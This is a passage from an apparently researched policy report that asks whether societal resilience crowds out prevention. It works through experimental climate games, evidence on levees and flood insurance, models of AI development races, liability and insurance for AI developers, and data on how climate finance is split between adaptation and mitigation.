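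*The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 7,504 students. Each group of four had two players with 120 units and two with 80. Protecting the whole group cost 160 units, or 40 each, and private protection cost 60. Richer players were more likely to buy private protection in every country, and overall 62% of them did, compared with 32% of poorer players. It made no difference whether players had earned their larger budgets in a test or won them in a lottery.

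About 61% of groups raised the 160 units for the group's solution, but in four fifths of those groups at least one player had also bought private protection and so paid for safety twice. Because players failed to coordinate, the average group finished with 86 units, less than if everyone had paid only for the group's solution (240) or only for their own (160). About 16% of poorer players and 6% of richer ones had no protection in the end. Every group had the private option, so the study does not measure how much more they would have cooperated without it.

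### Games with shared protection

Nobody can use solar geoengineering to protect only themselves. In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022), 120 American students played a game in groups of three. In each round, players had 100 units and could invest any of them in mitigation, which reduced everyone's losses. Some sessions added a second stage in which anyone could use geoengineering for free. It worked predictably but could not remove all the damage. Each player preferred a different amount, and the highest amount anyone chose applied to the whole group.

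Players who could use geoengineering invested an average of 41.0 units in mitigation, compared with 32.6 for players who could not. In the first five rounds, before geoengineering became available, both sets of players had invested about 48. One likely reason is that players feared each other's choices. The player who wanted the most geoengineering imposed it on the rest, and groups used about 25% more than was best for them. More mitigation reduced the need for geoengineering, and so the harm such a player could do.

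In a second game, from *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023), groups of four could avoid all losses by contributing 100 of their 200 tokens. If they fell short, any one player could use geoengineering, which would either save everyone's remaining tokens or destroy them all.

| Chance that geoengineering would succeed | Average group contribution (tokens) |
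|---|---|
| No geoengineering available | 77.9 |
| 10% | 95.0 |
| 30% | 92.3 |
| 50% | 93.2 |
| 90% | 65.4 |

Contributions rose in every case except when geoengineering was very likely to work. The fall at a 90% chance of success is consistent with crowding out, but it is not statistically significant and rests on just 36 group decisions. At a 50% chance, players contributed more, even though people who cared only about their expected earnings would mostly have contributed nothing and gambled on the technology. The players may have feared that someone else would gamble for them.

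In *Climate Games*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024) removed that danger by designing a game in which geoengineering would either prevent the disaster or do nothing. Four online participants played citizens, each with $1 to lose, who could prevent the disaster by contributing $1.60 between them. A fifth played a policymaker, who knew the chance that geoengineering would work and decided whether to use it, at no cost. Citizens learned only the policymaker's decision, and they contributed the same amount either way. In a second experiment, people who had heard about geoengineering gave only slightly less than people who had not, and average contributions were around 50 cents in every condition.

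The policymakers did more damage than the citizens. Using geoengineering could only help, but just 39% of them used it when its chance of success was lowest, at 10%, compared with 99% when it was highest. *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022), the article on the same research, attributes this to policymakers expecting citizens to contribute less. Some policymakers may instead have thought a 10% chance was not worth taking. If they did fear complacency, they denied their groups a free protection because of a reaction that never came. An official who holds back a resilience programme for fear of complacency could be making the same mistake.

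### Why the results differ

| Game | Who the protection covers | How well it works | Price | Effect on prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | The buyer | Always | 1 to 1.7 times a fair share of prevention | Large fall |
| Cherry and colleagues, predictable geoengineering | Everyone | Partly, and too much does harm | Free | Rise |
| Cherry and colleagues, risky geoengineering | Everyone | 10% to 90% chance, and failure is disastrous | Free | Rise, except at 90% |
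| Andrews and colleagues | Everyone | 10% to 90% chance, and failure is harmless | Free | Little or none |

The evidence on price and reliability is the most direct, because researchers varied each of them within a single game. Cheaper private protection reduced cooperation. The option of geoengineering increased cooperation, but no longer did so when geoengineering was very likely to work. Cheap protection that people trust is therefore the most likely to crowd out prevention.

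None of these experiments compared private and shared protection at the same price and reliability, so the view that private protection does more to crowd out prevention rests on comparing different games. There is still good reason to expect it, because players who protect themselves take money out of the group's budget and no longer need the group to succeed, whereas shared protection leaves everyone facing the same outcome. Fear of the protective technology is a better explanation than sharing alone for why mitigation rose in the two games by Cherry and colleagues. Andrews and colleagues also studied shared protection, but theirs could do no harm, and contributions hardly changed.

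### Private and shared protection against AI

Any conclusion about AI is an inference from these climate games. Most of the players were students with little at stake, and unlike governments, they couldn't talk to each other or sign treaties.

A bank's hardened network and a rich state's reserve power supply are private protection. Patches to common software are shared protection, because everyone who installs them is safer. Some work can be either. For example, a state that discovers a weakness in a widely used program can publish the fix or quietly repair only its own systems.

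Private protection is probably the greater threat to an agreement that limits dangerous development. A rich state that trusts its own defences has less to gain from signing. If the leading developers are also based there, it has the most business to lose, and an agreement without it would achieve little. Poorer states would then be like the poorer players, who needed cooperation most and could not achieve it alone.

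Shared protection also reduces what states gain from an agreement, but it does so for all of them, so no state can stay out on the grounds that it alone is safe. It has its own free-rider problem, however, because every state can use a patch that another has paid for.

The games probably overstate how attractive private protection against AI should be, because in most of them the protection never failed. A government that knew its defences might fail would have a stronger reason to cooperate, but one that overestimated its defences would not. In the two-country example, if both countries rely on protection that fails completely, each pays $15 billion, almost twice the cost of the agreement.

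AI systems that watch for misaligned ones might alarm other states as well as voters. If one state planned to release these monitors on other countries' computers, its neighbours might accept limits on AI development to make the release unnecessary. Relying on such fear would be unwise, because even with the threat of geoengineering, 71% of groups in the risky game failed to contribute enough to avoid all losses.

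The payoff table suggests that states should negotiate limits before they finish building private defences. They could also make protection a benefit of joining the agreement, for example by warning members first about new attacks. Withholding patches from outsiders would be riskier, because a misaligned system could spread from their machines. Malthouse and colleagues mention an earlier study in which groups often chose to abolish private protection, which increased cooperation. Abolishing it would be a bad policy for AI, since hospitals need backups whether or not states reach an agreement.

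An agreement also needs a way to deal with states that stay out or cheat. When Gross and De Dreu let players fine each other, more groups solved the problem together. But players who had protected themselves fined the cooperators in return, and groups ended up poorer overall. A common body that sets penalties might avoid this retaliation, but rich states may resist it. Gross and colleagues let players vote on whether an outsider should decide for the group. The outsiders favoured group solutions and would have narrowed the gap between rich and poor. In the unequal groups, 51% of poorer players and 37% of richer ones voted to hand over the decision.

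## Whether developers take bigger risks when society is better protected

Voters and states influence AI development from outside, but developers decide how fast to build and how much to test. If backup systems and emergency teams make a disaster less damaging, a developer may accept a higher chance of causing one. The best evidence from outside the laboratory on how people respond to protection comes from floods, because levees and flood insurance have existed long enough for researchers to see whether people become less careful.

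### Levees and flood insurance

When people feel safe behind a river levee, they may build more houses there, so a flood that gets over the levee does more damage. Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, found that new levees raised the rate of house building by more than 50% compared with areas that had none. The effect weakened over time but lasted for decades.

A levee can reduce total expected damage even if it leads to more building. If there are 50% more houses, the total still falls as long as the levee cuts the expected damage to each house by more than a third. Some levees don't protect every house, though. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes a study of the Mississippi River system that found levees prevented $51 million of damage a year in one district but raised the risk of flood damage for a third of the homes behind them.

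Governments may also build levees where towns are already growing, which would make levees seem to cause more growth than they do. To account for this, *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Springer Nature Communities) compared land behind thousands of American levees with the surrounding counties, using about 70 years of records. After construction, urban growth sped up more behind the levees than around them. Some counties showed the opposite pattern, and the overall effect has since reversed, which the paper suggests may be due to regulation. If so, building rules can keep new development from offsetting a levee's benefit.

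People who build behind a levee bear much of the loss themselves if it fails, so building there is mostly risk compensation. Insurance is a better test of moral hazard, because the insurer pays for the loss. In *Moral Hazard in Natural Disaster Insurance Markets* (2017), Hudson, Botzen and colleagues used four statistical models to study households in Germany and the United States and found no moral hazard.

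The Wharton Risk Center's *Characteristics and Protective Behaviors of Hazard Insurance Purchasers* (2017), a summary of this study and a companion one, reports slight signs that insured homeowners take more precautions than uninsured ones. In a survey of more than 1,000 homeowners in flood-prone parts of New York City, about six months after Hurricane Sandy, 42% of those with flood insurance had taken long-term precautions such as raising their electrical equipment, compared with 30% of those without. The two groups did not differ significantly in their emergency preparations.

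However, cautious people may be more likely both to buy insurance and to protect their homes, which could hide moral hazard. Suppose that 60% of cautious owners and 20% of other owners take precautions when uninsured, and that insurance lowers both figures by 10 percentage points. If 80% of insured owners but only 25% of uninsured owners are cautious, then 42% of insured owners and 30% of uninsured owners will take precautions. These figures match the New York ones, even though insurance makes both kinds of owner less careful in this example.

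One check is to look at people who bought insurance because they had to. They made up about 44% of the New York respondents, and they too had taken more long-term precautions than uninsured owners. But American law requires insurance mainly for mortgaged homes in high-risk areas, whose owners have more reason to prepare.

*Investigating moral hazard and property-level flood resilience measures through panel data* (Hudson and Berghäuser, 2023) studied the same 227 German households 9, 18 and 45 months after a flood in 2013. It found no sign that insured households were slower to add precautions or less likely to plan them. The sample was small, and all these households had recently suffered flood damage, which may have kept even the insured ones careful.

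Moral hazard appears in some experiments. Hudson and Berghäuser cite work by Mol and colleagues, who found it when the deductible (the part of a loss the policyholder pays) was low, but not when it was high. This suggests that people stay careful if they have to pay a large enough share of a loss.

AI developers have more reason to take risks than these households do. An insured family can still lose its possessions or a relative in a flood, and it gains little by leaving the house unprotected. A developer can gain a great deal by skipping tests, while most of the harm from an accident falls on others. Hudson and Thieken (2022) note that researchers have studied households' flood precautions more than those of businesses. The levee results are probably more relevant to AI, because builders took advantage of the profitable land that levees opened up.

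### Races between developers

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams that race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e measures the hostility between teams.

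Suppose there are two teams, and the leader's skill exceeds the follower's by g. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below s − g, so winning is worth at most s − g to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The leader therefore keeps its lead only if

s − g ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ g/e

With g = 0.12 and e = 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. A closer race or more hostility makes disaster more likely.

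If resilience prevents a share d of the loss, a disaster is worth d instead of 0. The follower then has less to lose by cutting corners, and the same comparison gives s = (1 − d)g/e. The table shows the results, with the loss from an unprotected disaster set at 1.

| Share of the loss that resilience prevents | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 40% | 0.40 |
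| 25% | 0.45 | 55% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 70% | 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 85% | 0.21 |

In this example, a modest amount of resilience slightly raises the expected loss, and resilience lowers it only if it prevents more than a third of the damage. The leader might prefer to stay careful, but it would then lose to a follower that takes more risk.

Robert Trager and colleagues study a related problem, in which developers trade safety against performance and more capable systems are harder to make safe. Suppose a laboratory has 100 engineers and assigns 40 of them to safety. If new testing tools let 20 people do the same work, the laboratory can keep all 40 on safety and lower its risk, or move 20 to building a more powerful model. The second choice could leave it with more risk than before. These tools improve prevention, but resilience also gives developers extra safety that they can give up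 to move faster.

### A hazard that every laboratory shares

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies this behaviour. In the paper, three laboratories race through the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering for AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Moving faster improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize but raises the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three companies. Each laboratory considers only its own potential loss, even though its speed increases the danger for everyone.

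In the main scenario, the laboratories spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they chose a common pace to maximise their joint value, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats them as illustrations, not estimates.

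Gan then makes safety research 25% more productive. If the laboratories kept the same pace, this would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the chance falls only to 66%. This increase cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk, and up to a third when safety research improves further.

Gan does not vary the size of the loss, but the model's payoff formula shows the effect of a smaller loss. The formula uses cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk over time, so a risk of 1% a month for a year gives 0.12. In the main scenario, a laboratory accepts another month of delay only if that month would lower the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083.

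Let S be the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and suppose that resilience lets each company keep a share k of its value if one happens. A company then expects to keep k + (1 − k)S of its value. A small extra hazard h lowers S by hS, so it reduces the company's expected value by the fraction

h × (1 − k)S / [k + (1 − k)S]

Without resilience, k is zero and this fraction is h. With S at 25% and k at only 10%, it is 0.69h, so the company gives the danger about a third less weight. It now accepts a month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.12.

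In Gan's scenario, a month of delay is never worth that much to a racing laboratory. All three laboratories would therefore raise capability research to the model's upper limit of 95% of their computing power and finish in 14.6 months, with an 81% chance of catastrophe. Protecting a tenth of the laboratories' value would hardly change their own expected loss, but anyone without protection would face more danger.

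The result depends on whom the resilience protects. The company's payoff includes only its own value, so a hospital generator that saves patients' lives but does nothing for the company would not change how fast the company moves. In practice, protecting the public is hard to separate from protecting the company, because a disaster that harms fewer people is also less likely to lead to ruinous lawsuits or a shutdown order. Even so, a developer that ignores most of the harm it might do to the public has little reason to react when the public becomes safer.

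A limit on how fast AI is developed would stop developers from trading added safety for speed. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no such limit. Gan concludes that the accord could lower the risk but would not slow the race.

### An experiment with a race

These models assume that developers calculate the best response to a change in risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave by pairing online participants as rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each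 round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

A winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who chose unsafe development half the time had a 30% chance of a setback. The table covers the 338 participants in the main analysis, from the second round onwards.

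| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe choices | Participants from South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 69% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 23% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 43% |

The researchers planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found no difference between them. They added the 10% group later, after seeing early results. Its players made unsafe choices about eight percentage points more often, as risk compensation would predict. But this gap was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as nationality and attitude to risk, and the groups came from quite different populations.

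Even if the gap is real, it is small compared with the gain in safety. With a maximum risk of 60%, a player with the average record faced a 33% chance of a setback after winning. With a maximum of 10%, the chance was 6.4%, and it would have been 5.6% if players had not become bolder. Players therefore lost only about 3% of the gain by becoming bolder, far less than the laboratories lose in Gan's model.

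The rival's behaviour mattered more. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development roughly doubled after a rival's unsafe choice. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes players reckless, is less consistent and was statistically significant in only some of the analyses. The original plan did not include tests for any of these patterns, and they do not prove that one player's choice caused the other's.

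The setback in this game hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment can't show how people behave when their risks endanger others and those others become better protected, which is the usual situation for an AI developer. Researchers could test this by making the setback destroy bystanders' money and protecting some of that money in half the games.

### The climb to Armageddon

Protection might do harm even if developers never react to it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, subtitled "A Climb to Armageddon?", imagine a rock climber who is four feet above the ground and certain to fall at some point. She asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it could turn a few broken bones into a death. They argue that safety measures for AI may work like the chalk:

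1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point. One of their definitions is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached when it first fails.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make the world worse.

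If all four premises are true, people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is hard to believe.

Optimists reject the first premise because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety depends on fallible people and equipment, that it gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, and that a brief lapse is enough to cause disaster. These are reasons to expect a failure eventually, but they do not make one certain. A measure that halves the chance of a serious failure ever happening lowers the expected damage unless it also makes that failure at least twice as bad.

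The third premise is true of some safety measures but not others. Alignment research may resemble chalk, since it can let developers build and sell more powerful systems, but a halt to development does not, because it stops them from building such systems. A reader on the LessWrong page about *AI Safety* makes this objection and points out that a pause is the main measure that Yudkowsky and others want.

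Resilience is more like a cushion on the ground. Cappelen and colleagues call resilience mitigation and treat it as a challenge to the second premise, because a higher fall need not be worse if the landing is softer. They reply that mitigation depends on the same fallible people and equipment as other safety measures, and that undoing damage is harder than causing it. For example, anyone can make ripples in a pond with a stone, but smoothing them out would take very precise work. They accept that these points show only that mitigation may be inadequate, not that it does harm.

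Better societal protection could also do harm. It might encourage faster development, as in the race models, or postpone the first serious failure until AI is more powerful. It might also make the timing of failure less predictable, which can raise the expected damage. For example, if damage grows with the square of an AI system's power, a failure at power 10 does 100 units of damage, while a failure equally likely to happen at power 8 or 12 does 104 on average.

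Whether resilience does more good than harm then depends on how much it reduces the damage from a failure and how much more powerful it lets AI become before the first one. Under the same formula, a programme that halves the damage from any given failure is worth having unless it lets AI become over 41% more powerful before it first fails. Nobody knows the true relationship between power and damage, but effective resilience can clearly outweigh the harm from some extra power.

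The argument also measures safety by the size of the first failure, which can be misleading. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it also saves 2,000 lives. They answer that the loss of the village might have led the town to protect itself. Their answer assumes that people learn from small disasters, but elsewhere in the paper they doubt that people can learn fast enough to keep up with AI.

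The case against resilience is strongest if small failures would make people stop and resilience makes those failures easy to ignore. OpenAI continued testing after early warnings in 2026, which suggests that small failures do not reliably make people stop. Treating contained failures as failures is a better answer than leaving society exposed. If a hospital's backups prevent deaths when an AI system goes wrong, investigators could still ask what would have happened without them, and regulators could still suspend the system.

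### Keeping the loss with the developer

Liability law can make a developer pay for harm to other people, but it can't take more than the developer has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion causes a disaster that costs $100 billion. It loses $10 billion, and it would lose the same if resilience halved the damage, so resilience gives it no new reason to be careless, though it already had too little reason to be careful. But if resilience lowers the damage from $15 billion to $5 billion, the company's loss falls from $10 billion to $5 billion, and it may take more risks.

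Compulsory insurance could make the company take more of the potential loss into account. If it had to insure against the full $100 billion, its premium could reflect all of that damage and how careful the company was. Better resilience would lower the premium, and the company might then take more risk, but only if the benefit to it exceeded the extra premium for that risk. Any crowding out would then be close to efficient.

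*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance would make AI developers safer despite moral hazard. Insurers can leave part of each loss with the developer, inspect its work, refuse cover to careless companies and reject claims from companies that break the terms. The deductible experiments support leaving part of each loss with the developer. Companies are also more likely than households to respond to their deductibles. The Wharton Risk Center reports that 62% of American respondents with homeowners' insurance did not know their deductible.

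Trout thinks that insurance can help most with catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because customers and competitors put too little pressure on companies to prevent them. But insurers have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged clients to comply only superficially. Trout therefore favours a law that makes major developers buy catastrophe cover from a specialised insurer, ideally one that they own jointly, so that each has a reason to watch the others. The law would forbid a developer to rely on an insurer that it owned alone, because the developer would then still bear the risk. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though the company did not fund the research.

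If a developer expects the government to pay the victims or save the company, it expects to bear less of the loss and has less reason to prevent accidents. A compensation fund for AI accidents should therefore be able to recover its money from the developer responsible. That requires investigators who can trace the harm to its source, which may be difficult when a misaligned system has spread through many networks. The prospect of payments after the harm, whether through lawsuits or insurance, cannot deter a developer from risking a catastrophe that would leave no courts to enforce them, so the largest risks need rules that apply beforehand.

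### Resilience as a reason to proceed

Developers may also cite resilience publicly to defend what they are doing. In June 2026, Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the resilience programme at its nonprofit foundation, compared AI to fire and electricity. "There is no way to align fire," he told the journalist Alex Heath, and he said the same of electricity, adding that people need to be resilient to the outcomes. In *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, Heath (2026) took the word "resilience" to imply that OpenAI is comfortable presenting the advance of AI as inevitable.

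That is Heath's interpretation. Zaremba gives prevention a larger role in *Resilience in the age of AI*, the foundation's announcement of the programme, saying that solving alignment "remains critical" but is only one part of what is needed. Safety research on AI models, including alignment, is one of the four areas the programme will fund first. The foundation's official position is therefore that resilience should supplement alignment, not replace it.

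The comparison with fire and electricity is also weaker than it sounds. Neither has goals or adapts to the people trying to control it, so "aligning" them would be meaningless. In his own history of electricity, Zaremba credits insulated wires, circuit breakers and independent product testing. Testing a product before sale is closer to prevention than to resilience, so a reader could fairly conclude from the same history that AI needs strict testing before release.

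Neither source shows that OpenAI built or released a system sooner because society was better protected. Zaremba's remarks could at most serve as a justification, a reason given for a decision whether or not it influenced that decision. Resilience is a cause only if OpenAI would have decided differently without it. If resilience is only a justification, taking it away would not make OpenAI more careful.

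Companies can also gradually take bigger risks without considering society's defences. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on the shuttle's rockets after earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Because of pressure to keep to the schedule, people who urged caution had to prove the danger. An AI company might similarly speed up because of competition and past luck, and cite society's resilience only when asked to justify the decision.

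Resilience could contribute to this kind of drift even if nobody cites it as a reason. When good defences stop a failure from doing harm, managers may conclude that the system was safe and relax the next test. Resilience would then weaken prevention, and outsiders could not tell from the company's public statements.

Records of decisions would help to separate these possibilities. If a company commits in its risk assessment to release a model only after hospitals and banks have installed certain security fixes, and then waits for them, the fixes affected the decision. They probably had no effect if the company set the release date first and added a passage on resilience just before the announcement. A company becoming more cautious again after a defence failed would also be evidence that the defence had influenced its decisions.

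Comparing different risks within one company would provide stronger evidence. Suppose a government greatly improves its defences against cyberattacks but not against biological attacks, and a developer then shortens its cybersecurity tests from six weeks to four. If its biological tests stay at six weeks, the better defences are a plausible cause. If the developer cuts both to four weeks, competition or a tighter schedule is more likely. Researchers would need data from several companies and repeated changes to be confident. Developers would also have to disclose how long they test each model and why they shorten a test.

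## How money and skilled people are divided

A resilience programme can take resources from prevention even if it doesn't change anyone's opinion of the danger. A ministry can't spend the same money on a testing laboratory and on backup power, and an engineer can't work full-time on both. Climate finance provides a long public record of such choices, because rich countries report how much of their climate money for poorer countries goes to mitigation and how much to adaptation.

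### The climate record

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates in its 2026 *Adaptation Gap Report* that developing countries received $28.2 billion to $31.7 billion in international public finance for climate adaptation in 2024, according to Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026). That is about a billion dollars more than the year before, but they will need roughly $305 billion a year by 2035.

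In 2025, governments at COP30, the UN climate conference in Brazil, called for adaptation finance to triple by 2035. UNEP expects that tripling would bring in $85 billion to $120 billion a year and cover 20% to 29% of the need. Reuters' *Rich countries fall far short on climate adaptation funding, UN says* (2026) also gives a need of $420 billion a year by 2035, which fits both percentages and is probably the $305 billion need adjusted for future inflation.

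The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes a broader count of climate finance from rich countries to poorer ones. It includes private investment that public money helped to attract. Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024* lists $86.9 billion for mitigation, $34.7 billion for adaptation and $15.1 billion for "cross-cutting" projects that serve both. OECD figures show that adaptation's share doubled from 17% in 2016 to 34% in 2020, then fell to about 25% in 2023 and 2024.

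The Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation, tries to count all climate investment worldwide, including what companies and households spend in their own countries. Its total reached $2 trillion in 2024, according to *Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31* (Thwaites, 2026). The UN's global count is similar, averaging $1.9 trillion a year for 2023 and 2024, according to *Global Climate Finance Hits $1.9tn a Year* (Climate Solutions News, 2026). Adaptation made up only about 5% of the Initiative's total for 2021 and 2022.

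### Why adaptation's share ranges from 5% to 46%

| What the count covers | Adaptation's share |
|---|---|
| All climate investment in all countries, 2021–22 (Climate Policy Initiative) | About 5% |
| Finance from rich to poorer countries, 2024 (OECD) | 25% |
| The same, if all cross-cutting projects count as adaptation | 36% |
| The same flows, with loans at their grant value, 2024 (Oxfam) | Roughly 40–45% |
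| Finance to the least developed countries and small island states (OECD) | 46% |

Private investment explains most of the gap between the first two rows. Investors will build a solar farm without government help because they can sell the electricity, but a sea wall produces nothing they can sell. Some adaptation also goes uncounted because nobody labels it as adaptation. For example, a city that fits wider drains to cope with heavier rain will probably record the cost as drainage.

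Loans explain much of the rest. The OECD counts a loan at face value, although the borrower has to pay it back. Suppose a rich country gives $10 million for flood warnings and lends $90 million for a wind farm, on terms that save the borrower $15 million compared with a commercial loan. Adaptation gets 10% of the money if the loan is counted at face value, but 40% if only the $15 million saving is counted.

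Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by around $100 billion* (2026) makes this kind of adjustment, and also discounts projects whose link to the climate seems exaggerated. It values the 2024 money at $33 billion to $45 billion, including $15 billion to $18 billion for adaptation. Oxfam is campaigning for more grants, but it is reasonable to estimate, as Oxfam does, how much the money costs the countries that provide it. That cost is the better measure for crowding out, because a loan that a donor expects to recover in full takes little from the donor's other programmes.

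The last row reflects what poor countries need. The least developed countries produce few emissions to cut and have a lot to protect.

Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* notes that governments have never agreed on a definition of climate finance. An advocate can therefore cite a respectable source to claim that adaptation gets either a twentieth of the money or nearly half of it.

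### Promises of balance

The Paris Agreement of 2015 says that climate finance for developing countries "should aim to achieve a balance" between adaptation and mitigation, but doesn't define balance. Carbon Brief's *Five charts which explain the ‘gap’ in finance for climate adaptation* (2025) reports that more of the money was still going to mitigation ten years later.

The Green Climate Fund, which governments set up under the UN climate convention, has a more precise rule. It aims over time to split its money equally between mitigation and adaptation, counting loans by their grant value. Such a rule can cause crowding out or crowding in, depending on where new money comes from. If the fund's total is fixed and its board raises adaptation's share from 50% to 60%, mitigation loses a dollar for every dollar that adaptation gains. But if the fund has $500 million for each and a donor offers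 another $100 million for adaptation only, the fund would have to move $50 million of its own money to mitigation to keep the split equal, leaving $550 million for each.

But the rule covers little of the world's adaptation money. The Green Climate Fund and two other UN-backed funds together supported nearly $920 million of new adaptation projects in 2024, according to IISD, a sustainable development research institute. That is about 3% of UNEP's total.

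Negotiators made little progress on the larger sums at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Mutsila's *SA’s triple adaptation fails to make COP31 agenda* (2026) reports that African countries wanted the tripling of adaptation finance on the agenda but did not get it. A late draft of the conference's main agreement kept the tripling pledge but dropped the figure of $120 billion, according to Eco-Business' *COP31 draft retains adaptation finance pledge*. The whole agreement failed when the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes a text without clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance.

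Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, write from the developing countries' side and blame the collapse on the EU's insistence on fossil fuels. They report that governments adopted decisions on national adaptation plans and the global goal on adaptation, but that talks on the main work programme for mitigation ended without agreement. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, governments also agreed that the Adaptation Fund, one of the smaller UN-backed funds, would serve only the Paris Agreement. This changes who runs the fund but doesn't change how much money it has.

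### Whether adaptation took money from mitigation

Funding for climate adaptation can grow even as its share of a budget falls. If a donor spends $25 million of a $100 million budget on adaptation one year and $30 million of $130 million the next, adaptation gains $5 million but its share drops from 25% to 23%. This is roughly what happened between 2020 and 2024. The OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) reports that adaptation finance was still growing at the end of that period, but mitigation finance grew faster over the period as a whole. Mitigation finance rose by $17.4 billion in 2023 alone.

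The years just before look more like crowding out. In earlier editions of the OECD's statistics, adaptation funding rose from about $17 billion in 2018 to $29 billion in 2020, while mitigation funding fell from about $56 billion to $49 billion. If the rise had caused the fall, each extra dollar for adaptation would have displaced about 60 cents of mitigation funding.

There are other explanations. The pandemic, which began in 2020, may have delayed the construction of power projects. A few big projects can also swing the totals. *The Climate Finance Files* (Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz, 2026) found that one high-speed railway in India accounted for more climate finance than all the off-grid solar power and local electricity grids in the developing world combined. In 2021, mitigation finance rose while adaptation finance fell by about $4 billion, which could also be a sign of competition.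 But both rose in each of the next two years, which would be surprising if they had been competing for a fixed sum.

Smaller changes may come from relabelling projects rather than moving money. In 2024 adaptation finance rose by $1.1 billion and mitigation finance fell by $0.4 billion, which looks like a displacement rate of about 0.4. But cross-cutting finance, which serves both aims, rose by $3.2 billion in the same year. Donors could have produced the whole fall in mitigation by relabelling $0.4 billion of mitigation projects as cross-cutting.

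Most of these figures are also commitments, not payments. Rivera and colleagues matched donors' commitments to recorded payments and could trace only $60.4 billion in payments for 2024, against the $101.6 billion of public finance that the OECD counts. Of the missing $41 billion, nearly $12 billion did not appear in the providers' own project records. Donors had committed the other $29 billion or so but not yet paid it, and would probably still pay about half. A government could announce an extra $1 billion for adaptation, pay $600 million of it, and leave its mitigation budget untouched. Comparing announcements would then give the wrong displacement rate.

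Spending on adaptation may displace spending on things other than mitigation. Rivera and colleagues calculate that 64% of the climate finance that governments gave directly in 2024 came from countries that have since cut their aid budgets or plan to. These countries can let their climate finance fall, or protect it by cutting other programmes. In the second case, the money for a new flood barrier might come from a school or a vaccination campaign, and researchers who looked only at mitigation would find no crowding out.

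General cuts can also hide competition within the climate budget. New pledges of public climate finance fell by more than 70% in 2026, according to *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026). When all climate funding shrinks, funding for adaptation and mitigation appears to move together, even if officials are competing for the remaining money.

To avoid these problems, an econometric study needs something that raises a donor's adaptation spending and has no other effect on its mitigation spending. Suppose a treaty created an adaptation fund and set each country's contribution by a formula. Researchers could compare countries that had to pay a lot more with similar countries that had to pay only a little more. If mitigation spending fell by an additional $30 million for each additional $100 million of required contributions, the displacement rate would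 be 0.3. That rate would be too high only if it exceeded the break-even rate, which is the return on adaptation divided by the return on mitigation.

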